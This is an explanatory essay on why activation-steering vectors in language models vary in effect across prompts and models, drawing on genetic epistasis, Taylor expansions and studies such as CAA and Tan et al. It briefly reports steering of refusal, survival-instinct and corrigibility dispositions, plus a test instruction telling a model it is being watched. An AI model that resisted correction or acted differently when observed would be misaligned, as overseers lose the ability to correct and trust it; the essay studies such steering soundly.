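# Context dependence of activation steering and what genetics says about it

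## Activation steering, gene knockouts and the question they share

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without changing the weights set in training. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before it produces the next word. Steering adds another list, the steering vector, to the activations partway through. Researchers have used steering vectors to make models more or less sycophantic, more or less likely to refuse requests, and warmer in tone.

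Suppose a researcher builds a vector that makes a model more honest on a few hundred test prompts. What would justify the claim that it will also do so on other kinds of prompts, or after the developer has trained the model further? In both cases, the same vector would be applied in a different context. Context here means anything, apart from the intervention itself, that could change the intervention's effect, including the input, the other properties active in the model at the time, and the weights.

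Geneticists have a similar problem. They disable a gene in one line of mice, observe what changes, and infer what the gene does. When another laboratory disables the same gene in a different line, it sometimes reaches a different conclusion. Biologists have measured such disagreements in several species, and their results are a useful comparison for the much newer experiments on steering.

### What a steering vector acts on

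Most current language models are transformers, and the usual place to steer one is its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it holds a vector that starts as a numerical code for that token. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original code and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector added at layer 13 is available to every layer after it.

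The stream only adds vectors, but the layers that read from it also perform other operations. Attention layers multiply stream vectors together to set how much one position in the text draws on another, and feed-forward layers contain units that respond to some inputs and not others. The same addition can therefore lead to different changes in the text. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, but Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many signals have to share those dimensions, so a vector aimed at one signal may well overlap with others.

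A feature is a direction in the activations (or sometimes a single unit) that researchers take to stand for one property. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties for which others have found such directions. Steering also requires a direction, such as the one for love versus hate, to stay roughly the same across a broad class of inputs. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) state this assumption in *Activation Addition*. They regard the success of their own vectors as evidence that the direction does stay the same and that it has a causal role, "at least in the limited set of contexts examined", which leaves open whether this holds in other contexts.

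Ablation does the opposite and removes something. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes two usual versions: zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, and mean ablation, which replaces it with the component's average over many texts. Neither removes a component cleanly. If a component's output normally hovers around 5, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to both versions and favors substituting the value that a neuron takes on an alternative input. All three methods gave the same qualitative result on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though substitution reduced accuracy the most. This gives more reason to trust the direction of an ablation effect than its size.

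### Contrastive activation addition

The simplest steering vectors come from a single pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference while the model processed a different prompt. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL, a small model, wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it.

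The two prompts in a single pair differ in many ways besides the intended one. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Its method, CAA, has become a standard one.

1. Collect multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. Write each question out twice, so that the two copies differ only in the answer letter at the end.
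2. Run the model on both copies and record the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, and average the differences over all the questions. The result is the steering vector.
4. While the model writes its reply, add this vector, times a coefficient, at every token position after the user's prompt.

In symbols, let $D$ be the set of questions. For a question $p$ with the answers $c_+$ and $c_-$, let $a_L(p, c)$ be the activation at layer $L$. The steering vector is

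$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D} \big[\,a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\,\big]$$

and steering replaces the activation $h_L$ at each chosen position with

$$h_L' = h_L + \alpha\, v_L .$$

A positive coefficient $\alpha$ should increase the behaviour, and a negative one should reduce it. The two copies of a question differ only in the answer letter, so subtracting their activations should remove most of what is specific to the question. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and chose the one that worked best, which was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. They kept the coefficient modest because large values made the generated text worse.

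The second formula has no term for the model's state before steering. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the coefficient alone may not determine the model's state after steering.

The original CAA results contain some evidence on context. Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter model on 50 new questions per behaviour, under three conditions: no system prompt (a standing instruction to the model), a system prompt that asked for the behaviour, and one that asked for its opposite. The survival-instinct vector, with a coefficient of 1, raised the average probability of the matching answer by 0.28, 0.26 and 0.28 in the three conditions, so its effect barely changed with the prompt. The effect of the vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, varied more.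 It raised the probability from 0.57 to 0.83 with no system prompt, but only from 0.53 to 0.59 under the opposing one. The starting points are nearly equal, so the smaller gain cannot come from a lack of room to rise. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy on these questions, from 0.63 to 0.60 with no system prompt. Panickssery and colleagues reported these results to show that steering can add to what prompting achieves, and for most of the behaviours it does.

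All of these figures are averages, which can hide large differences between questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined questions one at a time in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and found that, for some behaviours, the vector pushed the model's answer the wrong way on almost half of the questions.

### Genes, strains and knockouts

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making a product, usually a protein. Genes come in versions, called alleles, that differ by small changes in the DNA. A mouse or a human carries two copies of most genes. A phenotype is any measurable trait of an organism, such as its weight, how fast it grows, or how long it stays in the open part of a maze. A strain is a line of organisms that share nearly the same genome. Breeders produce strains of mice by mating brothers with sisters for many generations,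 until hardly any genetic variation remains within the line.

A knockout is an organism in which one gene no longer works, and the word also refers to the act of disabling the gene. Knockouts are the geneticist's basic causal test because correlations between genes and traits are a poor guide to cause. People who carry a certain allele may be taller on average, but they also tend to carry the alleles next to it on the chromosome, and they may share ancestry and upbringing. In a knockout experiment, the experimenter takes animals that are otherwise alike, disables the gene in some of them, houses them all the same way, and compares the groups. A consistent difference between the groups is an effect of the gene. Ablation in a neural network relies on the same reasoning.

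The test works only if the animals are otherwise alike. *Beyond Mendel* traces this requirement to Wilhelm Johannsen, the botanist who introduced the word "gene" and insisted on genetically uniform strains for what he called exact genetics. Biologists often keep to one strain. Much of the work on the roundworm *C. elegans* uses N2, a strain from Bristol that has adapted in several ways to life in the laboratory, according to *Cryptic genetic variation in a heat shock protein*.

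Uniformity makes the result clean but narrow. The experimenter has measured a reference effect, the effect in one chosen context. *The complex role of genetic background* (Goldstein and Ehrenreich, 2020) reviews many studies in which the same mutation acts differently in genetically different individuals. Geneticists call this a background effect and attribute it mainly to epistasis, in which the effect of one genetic change depends on which other variants are present. The differences can be large. *Beyond Mendel* cites a study of one mutant gene in 30 strains of mice, in which the choice of strain could have supported opposite conclusions about the gene's function.

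Even in HIV, which has very few genes, a mutation may make the virus resistant to a drug only when certain other mutations are present, according to a column in Quanta Magazine. The phrase "a mutation for drug resistance" leaves out that condition, and "an honesty vector" may leave out similar ones. A typical CAA result is an average effect with respect to prompts, because it covers many questions, but a reference effect with respect to weights, because it comes from one model.

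### How the two sets of experiments line up

| In genetics | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Knockout of a gene | Ablation of a component or feature |
| Graded change in a gene's activity | Steering coefficient |
| Other gene variants in the genome | Other active features |
| Strain | Model checkpoint (one saved set of weights) |
| Environment | Prompt |

Steering in the strict sense belongs in the second row of the table, because it turns something up or down by degrees, whereas a knockout removes it. Geneticists can also make graded changes, since different mutations of one gene can weaken it by different amounts. *How well do you know your mutation?* (Chandler, Chari and colleagues, 2017) adds that the strength of a mutation's effect depends on the genetic background and on the conditions in which the organism grew. The last three rows therefore matter for partial changes as well as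 complete ones.

The correspondence is imperfect, especially for the prompt. A mouse's diet may change how active its genes are but not which alleles it carries, so a geneticist can keep the genome constant while varying the cage or the food. In a language model, the prompt is the environment, but it also acts partly as background because, together with the weights, it determines which features are active. Someone who tests a steering vector on a new prompt therefore changes both environment and background, and cannot tell from the result alone which mattered. A knockout mouse also lacks its gene from conception, whereas a steering vector acts on a network that has finished training. This is one of several reasons to be cautious about applying findings from one field to the other.

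### Who has drawn the comparison

Interpretability researchers have for some years compared removing part of a model to knocking out a gene. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explained the removal of an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer) by calling it "loosely similar" to a genetic knockout. The term is now common, and *Unboxing the Black Box* gives "knockout" as another name for ablation.

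Some work from 2026 goes further and measures what a geneticist would call background effects. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 small must finish a sentence with the right one of two names. They measured each attention head's contribution twice, once with the rest of the model running on the original prompt and once with the rest running on an altered prompt. One head contributed 2.575 to the right name's lead over the wrong one when the rest of the model ran on the altered prompt, but only 0.294 when it ran on the original. They took their concepts from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, and their example of a reversed effect from an epidemiological study that linked drinking to more *H. pylori* infection in younger people and less in older people.

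*Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses the term "epistasis" for interactions between rows of a model's weights. It defines epistasis as the damage from removing two rows together minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences, removing one row raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 0.022 and removing another raised it by 0.006, but removing both raised it by 2.04. SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of ordinary text, showed the reverse. Removing one row nearly quadrupled the loss, but the damage almost entirely disappeared when they also removed a second row whose removal alone did almost no damage. Geneticists call this suppression. Tzanakakis and colleagues present these as single cases, which show that such interactions exist but not how common they are.

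Other evidence suggests that interactions sometimes matter little. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026), whose measurement scheme the epistasis work borrows, fitted a purely additive model to a set of refusal responses in Qwen-2.5-7B. The additive model explained 98.3% of the variance in held-out cases, leaving very little for interactions to explain for that behaviour and range of interventions.

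As of December 2026, no published work appears to use the genetics of background effects to draw conclusions about the reliability of steering. Two pieces come closest. A LessWrong post, *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, reports strong non-additivity in networks trained on single-cell data and suggests that language models probably have the same problem, but that is an inference from one kind of network to another. The essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares steering vectors to injected drugs. In some ways drugs are a closer analogy than knockouts, since a drug is given in doses, wears off, and doesn't change the genome. The advantage of knockouts is that a geneticist can make the same deletion in many strains under the same conditions and measure how often an effect seen in one strain holds in the others.

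## How a fixed intervention can have a varying effect

To say how much an effect differs between two strains, geneticists need a number for the difference. The simplest case has two factors, A and B, each either present or absent. A might be a deletion and B a variant that only one of the strains carries. In a language model, A might be a steering vector and B an instruction in the prompt. The experimenter measures the same outcome four times: with neither factor ($y_0$), with A alone ($y_A$), with B alone ($y_B$) and with both ($y_{AB}$). Epistasis is then

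$$\varepsilon = y_{AB} - y_A - y_B + y_0 = (y_{AB} - y_B) - (y_A - y_0).$$

The right-hand side is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. If it is zero, the effects of the two factors add up.

Suppose that $y_0 = 0$, $y_A = 2$, $y_B = 1$ and $y_{AB} = 0$. Without B, A raises the outcome by 2. With B, A lowers it from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. The average of A's two effects is +0.5, and the epistasis is −3. The formula is symmetric in A and B, so the effect of B also changes by −3, from +1 without A to −2 with it. A laboratory that tested A only without B would report an effect of +2, and one that tested A both ways and published the average would report +0.5, which is wrong for either setting.

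The formula is not specific to genes. In *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, Jansma (2025) derives it from a general theorem about wholes and their parts, and shows that epidemiologists and physicists use versions of it.

### One reference background or an average over all of them

With more factors, researchers have to choose a reference point. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) describes the two main options. Biochemists usually measure every effect and interaction from one reference genotype, the "wild type", which gives A an effect of +2 in the example above. The alternative is to average each effect over all the backgrounds in which they could measure it, which gives +0.5. The paper compares the first option to a Taylor expansion, which describes a function near one point, and the second to a Fourier expansion,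 which describes the function as a whole.

The Walsh-Hadamard transform yields all the averaged terms at once. List the four outcomes in the order neither, A, B, both, and multiply:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{mean} \\ \text{A} \\ \text{B} \\ \text{A}\times\text{B} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & & & \\ & -\tfrac12 & & \\ & & -\tfrac12 & \\ & & & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 \\ 0.5 \\ -0.5 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

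The matrix of ones and minus ones does the comparing. Its second row adds up the outcomes without A and subtracts the outcomes with A. The weight of $-\tfrac12$ then flips the sign, so that a positive number means A raises the outcome, and averages over the two backgrounds. To add another factor, write the matrix $H_n$ four times in a square and reverse the signs of the copy at the bottom right:

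$$H_{n+1} = \begin{pmatrix} H_n & H_n \\ H_n & -H_n \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_0 = 1.$$

In general, a term that involves $q$ of the $n$ factors gets the weight $(-1)^q / 2^{\,n-q}$, because there are $2^{\,n-q}$ backgrounds to average over.

Now add a third factor, C. Let the outcome be 1 with C alone, 3 with A and C, 2 with B and C, and 4 with all three. The two ways of counting give these terms:

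| Factors present | Outcome | Term from one reference | Term averaged over backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.625 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| A and C | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 3 | 3 |

With C present, A raises the outcome by 2 whether or not B is there, so the interaction between A and B has gone from −3 to 0. That change of +3 is the third-order term, the amount by which a third factor alters the interaction of the other two:

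$$\varepsilon_{ABC} = y_{ABC} - y_{AB} - y_{AC} - y_{BC} + y_A + y_B + y_C - y_0.$$

Testing the factors in pairs would not have revealed it. Starting from the reference background, C interacts with neither A nor B. An experimenter who added up the single effects and the pairwise interactions would predict an outcome of 1 for all three factors together, but the true value is 4.

A mutation's effect can reverse when another mutation is present. Poelwijk and colleagues analyzed data on a protein and the short peptide it binds to. A mutation in the peptide, T-2F, weakened binding by 2.22 kcal/mol when the protein was wild type, but strengthened it by 1.54 kcal/mol when the protein carried the mutation H372A. A further mutation in the protein brings the number of backgrounds to four. Across them, the effect of T-2F ranges from a weakening of about 2.2 kcal/mol to a strengthening of about 2.2,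 with an average strengthening of 0.41. Poelwijk and colleagues still prefer the average for judging what carries over from one system to another, and treat the wild-type effect as a fact about one particular protein.

A larger experiment from the same group supports that preference. Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, built all 8,192 combinations of the 13 mutations that separate a blue fluorescent protein from a red one. One mutation lowered brightness by 0.57 in their chosen background but raised it by 0.49 when a second mutation was present. A third mutation, which did little on its own, nearly eliminated this interaction, much as C does in the table. Yet 260 averaged terms, about 3% of the total, were enough to reconstruct the brightness of nearly every variant ($R^2 = 0.98$). The significant terms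 measured relative to the blue protein alone had no predictive power. Averaged terms up to pairs reached an $R^2$ of 0.87, so the few higher-order terms also mattered.

However, full averaging requires measuring every combination of factors, and each new factor doubles the number of combinations. In practice, people average over whatever contexts they have, so the result depends on the mix. Faure, Lehner and colleagues (2024), in *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis*, contrast the transform, which gives every possible genotype equal weight, with R. A. Fisher's older statistical approach, which weights genotypes by how common they are in a population. Averaging a steering vector's effect over a test set is like Fisher's approach, because it weights contexts by how common they are in the set. In the two-factor example, suppose B is a property of the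 prompt. The average effect of A is +1.7 if 10% of the test prompts have B and −0.4 if 80% do, so two careful testers could disagree about whether the same vector works on the same model.

### A steering effect as a Taylor expansion

Genes in these examples are present or absent, whereas activations vary continuously, so in a network the counterpart of counting from one reference is a literal Taylor expansion. Let $h$ be the model's state at the steered layer, and let $f(h)$ be the outcome that the later layers compute from it. A convenient outcome is the lead of one answer's logit over another's, a logit being the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the vector $v$ with coefficient $\alpha$ changes the outcome by

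$$f(h + \alpha v) - f(h) = \alpha\, \nabla f(h)\cdot v + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top H(h)\, v + \text{higher terms}.$$

The first term contains the slope of $f$ in the direction $v$. The second contains the matrix of second derivatives, $H(h)$ (unrelated to the Hadamard matrix above), which describes how the slopes change as the state $h$ changes. The slope and the matrix both depend on $h$, so a fixed $v$ and $\alpha$ can have a different effect in every state.

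The effect is the same in every state, for every coefficient $\alpha$, if and only if the slope along $v$ is the same in every state. If the effect is the same everywhere, dividing it by $\alpha$ and letting $\alpha$ shrink to zero gives the slope along $v$, which must therefore be the same everywhere too. Conversely, if the slope along $v$ is $c$ everywhere, the effect is $\alpha c$ everywhere. The function can still curve strongly in other directions, as long as moving in those directions doesn't change the slope along $v$.

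Now move the state by a second shift, $u$. This could be another steering vector, or the difference between the activations on two prompts. The epistasis formula applies directly:

$$f(h + \alpha v + \beta u) - f(h + \alpha v) - f(h + \beta u) + f(h) \approx \alpha\beta\; u^\top H(h)\, v.$$

The mixed second derivative $u^\top H v$ is the interaction between the two shifts per unit of each. If the slope along $v$ is 2, the mixed derivative is −3 and both coefficients are 1, the second shift changes the effect of $v$ from +2 to −1, as in the worked example. In this description, a prompt that reverses a steering vector's effect does so in the same way as a second vector.

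Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use the mixed derivative to bound the error of applying one steering vector to many prompts. They start from small trained changes to a model's weights and ask how the state at a given layer responds as those changes are scaled up from zero. The response is a direction in the activations that differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it over a dataset to get a single steering vector. They prove that the mean squared error of using this average is at most $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the largest distance between any two states in the dataset and $Q$ is the largest value of the mixed derivative with respect to state and strength. If $Q$ were zero, one vector would suit every prompt. When the prompts in a dataset are similar, $L$ is small, so a vector can look dependable on a narrow test set even if $Q$ is large.

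The size of these second derivatives is hard to predict from the layer that receives the vector. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied a related intervention that replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. They compared the curvature of the component itself with the curvature of the whole network from that point on. Across three families of models, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). As a warning sign, they propose the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order term. When this ratio is near 1, the effect can differ in size or even sign from what the slope alone predicts.

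### Normalization, thresholds and attention

The additions in the residual stream keep the slope equal, and so does the final matrix multiplication that turns the last state into logits. The condition fails at three kinds of operation in between.

Normalization rescales the stream vector to a standard size before a layer reads it. *Angular Steering* (2025) notes that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all do this before every attention and feed-forward layer. After rescaling, what counts is how far the addition turned the vector, and this depends on how long the vector was and where it already pointed. Take a state with two coordinates, steer by adding 3 to the first, and then divide by the length:

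- The state (0, 4) becomes (3, 4), which has length 5, so the first coordinate goes from 0 to 0.60.
- The state (0, 40) becomes (3, 40), and the first coordinate goes from 0 to only 0.07.
- The state (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), and the first coordinate goes from 0.60 to 0.83.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, make the same point about CAA, that a fixed addition produces a different alignment at each token. The amount of variation depends on the model. They found that the lengths of stream vectors are fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but vary much more in Gemma. They also trained simple classifiers to detect concepts such as sentiment and toxicity in the activations. Classifiers given only the direction of the vector did about as well as those given the whole vector, while those given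 only its length did little better than chance. The concept is thus encoded in the direction, which a fixed addition changes by a different amount at each token.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that as the coefficient grows, normalization makes the logits converge to values set by the steering vector alone. In this limit, the steered output is the same for every prompt. The effect of steering is the steered output minus the unsteered one, so it varies across prompts exactly as much as the unsteered output does.

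Feed-forward layers contain units with activation thresholds. The simplest kind outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If a steering vector adds 2 to the unit's input, an input of −3 becomes −1 and the output stays at 0. With an input of −1, the output rises by 1, and with an input of +1, it rises by the full 2. Most units in current models have a smoother bend, but the effect still depends on the input. For a hard threshold, the Taylor expansion can miss the effect entirely. At an input of −1, the slope and the second derivative are both zero, so the expansion gives a change of 0, but the output actually rises by 1.

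A single such unit can also reverse an effect. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and let the outcome be

$$y = 2A + B - 3\max(0,\; A + B - 1).$$

The unit switches on only when both factors are present, and its output then lowers the outcome. The four values are 0, 2, 1 and 0, as in the worked example. One threshold and one negative weight are therefore enough for a network to turn a helpful intervention into a harmful one.

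Attention makes the effect of steering depend on the rest of the text. Each position forms a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector of every position it can look back to. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) shows that adding the steering vector $r$ to the query changes the score for token $j$ by an amount proportional to $r \cdot k_j$, where $k_j$ is that token's key. If all the scores rose equally, the softmax would cancel the change, so the effect depends on the differences between keys, and the keys come from the rest of the context. The same $r$ can draw attention toward one token in one text and away from a similar token in another.

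For vectors added to queries, the dependence on context is part of how the steering works. Luo and colleagues removed from the steering vector the directions in which the keys vary most. Removing directions that account for as little as 20% of the keys' variance was enough to stop most of the steering.

The same change in score can also have a large or small effect on a token's softmax weight, depending on the starting weight. When only the token's own key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle (*AtP*, 2024). *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight $w$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/w)$. For example, adding 2 to the score raises a weight of 0.01 only to 0.07, and it takes an increase of about 4.6 to raise it to one half.

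It is less clear how much of the variation in ordinary steering comes from attention scores. Luo and colleagues intervened only on queries because a vector added to the residual stream also reaches keys, values and feed-forward layers. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that steering vectors act mostly through the values. If the attention weights stay fixed, a change in the values passes through attention linearly. The same paper found that replacing a model's whole state with the state from another input kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. On this evidence, normalization and thresholds seem more likely than attention scores to cause the variation for vectors in the residual stream, though nobody seems to have measured how much each of the three contributes.

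### The scale of measurement

Some interactions arise only from the choice of measurement scale. Suppose a steering vector adds 2 to the logit of one of two answers in every context. If the answer's probability was 0.50, it rises to 0.88. If a system prompt had already raised the probability to 0.95, the vector raises it to 0.993. The vector therefore adds 0.38 without the system prompt and 0.04 with it. Applied to these probabilities, the epistasis formula gives an interaction of −0.34 between the vector and the system prompt, although their effects on the logit are additive.

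Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, separate this source of curvature from the others. They measure the outcome as a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of a target token. They show that the second derivative of this loss with respect to the steering vector is the sum of two parts. One comes from converting logits into the loss, and the other from the curvature of the network between the steered layer and the logits. The first part remains even if the logits respond linearly to the steering vector.

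It therefore helps to measure steering effects in both probability and logits, as Braun does. For example, in the original CAA experiments, the corrigibility vector's gain in probability shrank from 0.26 to 0.06 under an opposing system prompt. In logits, the gain shrank from about 1.3 to about 0.2. The conversion is rough because it starts from averages, but the drop is far too large for the choice of scale to explain.

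Geneticists have long argued over which scale to use when measuring interactions. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan note that for the binding of two molecules, the right scale follows from physics. Independent changes add up in the free energy, which is proportional to the logarithm of the binding constant. Differences between logits are logarithms of odds, so they are a natural candidate for the scale in a language model. Growth rates and other traits have no such physical basis for choosing a scale, and the choice can change the sign of the interaction. Suppose each of two deletions cuts a yeast strain's growth from 1 to 0.5, and both together cut it to 0.1. If losses should add, the expected growth is 0 and the interaction is positive. If they should multiply, the expected growth is 0.25 and the interaction is negative.

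Researchers who agree that effects multiply can still use different formulas to measure interactions. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, compared the ratio of observed to expected fitness with a widely used hybrid measure, which subtracts expected fitness from observed fitness. The two formulas always give the same sign for an interaction between two genes, though not the same size, but they can give different signs for three or more genes. When Chitra and colleagues reanalyzed 7,957 three-gene interactions in yeast with the ratio, 12% of them changed sign. Any claim that three features of a network "reinforce" or "suppress" one another could likewise depend on which formula is used.

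### Changes of size and changes of sign

Geneticists classify interactions between mutations by how one mutation changes the effect of another, and *Ensemble epistasis* gives the usual terms. In magnitude epistasis, a second mutation changes only the size of the first one's effect. In sign epistasis, a mutation that has a positive effect in one background has a negative effect in another. If this is true of both mutations, as in the worked example, it is called reciprocal sign epistasis. *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* describes sign epistasis as the greatest obstacle to predicting a phenotype.

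The distinction matters here because only changes of size can depend on the scale. A monotonic rescaling, such as the one from a logit difference to a probability, preserves order. If A raises the outcome from 0 to 2 on its own but lowers it when B is present, it does the same to the square root, the logarithm of one plus the outcome, and any other increasing function of the outcome. No such rescaling can give the two effects the same direction. When two factors change only the size of each other's effects, there is always some increasing scale on which the interaction disappears, although a scale that works for one pair of factors may fail for the next. Reversals in a model, such as those that Tan and colleagues measured question by question, must therefore be explained by the network or the test questions, not by the choice of units.

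This guarantee covers a single number and its rescalings, but not the probability of one word among thousands, which depends on the logits of all the others. Suppose a vector for sadness adds 2 to the logit of "sad", 4 to the logit of "despair" and nothing to the rest, in every context. In a neutral text, where "sad" has a probability of 0.09 and "despair" 0.01, steering raises "sad" to 0.32. In a gloomy text, where each starts at 0.45, steering lowers "sad" to 0.12 because "despair" displaces it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in a simplified model with linear logits, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls as the coefficient grows, and the peak comes at a different strength in each context. The combined probability of the two words rises in both texts, from 0.10 to 0.57 in the neutral one and from 0.90 to more than 0.99 in the gloomy one. A tester who tracked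 only "sad" would therefore record a reversal in the gloomy text even though the probability of the whole concept had increased.

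## The same steering vector on different inputs

Tan and colleagues were the first to measure on a large scale how much a steering vector's effect varies from question to question. They built CAA vectors for 40 datasets and tested them on two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion). A language model wrote most of the datasets to probe the views and dispositions of other models. One dataset tests for short-sightedness with choices such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

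For each question $x$, they recorded the logit of the answer that matches the behavior minus the logit of the other answer, $m(x, \alpha)$, at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to the seven values and called its slope the steerability. Because the coefficients are symmetric around zero, the slope for one question is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\, m(x, \alpha_i)}{\sum_i \alpha_i^2}.$$

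A steerability of 1 means raising the coefficient by 1 raises the matching answer's lead by about 1 logit. A negative value means the vector makes the behavior it is supposed to produce less likely.

The sign of this number is fairly reliable. The symmetric coefficients cancel the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, so a vector that works at small strengths but overshoots at large ones doesn't get a negative score for that reason alone. The measure also compares only the two answers, so a third word can't create a false reversal, as "despair" did in the earlier example.

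For every behavior, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some. The values usually formed one cluster around the median where steering worked well, but often formed two where it worked badly, sometimes with one below zero. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the worst datasets and nearly always arrived at the same layer, so a bad choice of layer doesn't explain the poor results.

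### Answer letters and Yes/No wording

Tan and colleagues suspected that some vectors had encoded the format of the questions along with the behavior. They split each dataset by whether the answer matching the behavior was A or B and, where the options were Yes and No, by whether it was Yes or No. Steerability often differed greatly between the splits. Steering generally worked better when the matching answer was Yes. Neither letter was consistently easier to steer toward; B was easier in one corrigibility dataset and A in one self-awareness dataset. Letter and wording explained much of the variance between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

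A format cue, such as whether the matching answer is labeled A or B, can split a dataset into questions where a steering vector has opposite effects. Suppose a vector always adds 0.5 to the lead of the matching answer and also adds 1 to the lead of A over B. The matching answer's lead then changes by +1.5 when that answer is A and by −0.5 when it is B. If each case makes up half of the dataset, the average effect is +0.5, even though half of the questions move in the wrong direction. This reversal requires no interaction inside the network. The vector favors A by the same amount every time, but A is the matching answer in only some of the questions.

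The training data contained as many matching A's as matching B's, but averaging cancels the letter cue only if the activations for A and B differ in the same way in both halves of the data. Any remainder ends up in the vector. Alternatively, the vector may contain no letter cue, and the network may respond to it differently when the matching answer is B. Splitting the datasets can't distinguish these two explanations. Correcting for the model's general bias toward one letter wouldn't help in either case, because it changes the starting point rather than the effect of steering.

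### New instructions in the prompt

People will apply a steering vector to prompts unlike the ones used to build it. To simulate this, Tan and colleagues wrote instructions that encourage or discourage each behavior, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They built vectors with a neutral prompt and tested them with one of these instructions in the user's message. In a harder version, they built vectors with a system prompt that encouraged the behavior and tested them with a user instruction that discouraged it, or the reverse.

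Behaviors that were steerable under the original prompt mostly remained steerable when the prompt changed. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although steering became weaker on average, particularly in Qwen. These correlations compare averages for whole datasets, so they don't show that steering works on the same questions under both prompts.

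Vectors carried over somewhat better between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The rank correlation between the gap in behavior and how well the vector carried over was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen), but it is inconvenient because people usually steer a model toward something it doesn't already do. The more the unsteered behavior differed between two prompts, the less the vectors built under those prompts pointed the same way, and this correlation was much stronger (−0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen). This fits Kunda and colleagues' bound, in which the error of using one vector for many prompts grows with the distance between the model's states.

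### Vectors built from different training prompts

If vectors fail because the training examples bring out the behavior poorly, better examples should make them more reliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025) tested this with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets from the same collection. They varied whether the training prompts included each of three elements: an answer already filled in at the end, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. They used the seven combinations with at least one element, because without any the positive and negative prompts would be identical. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

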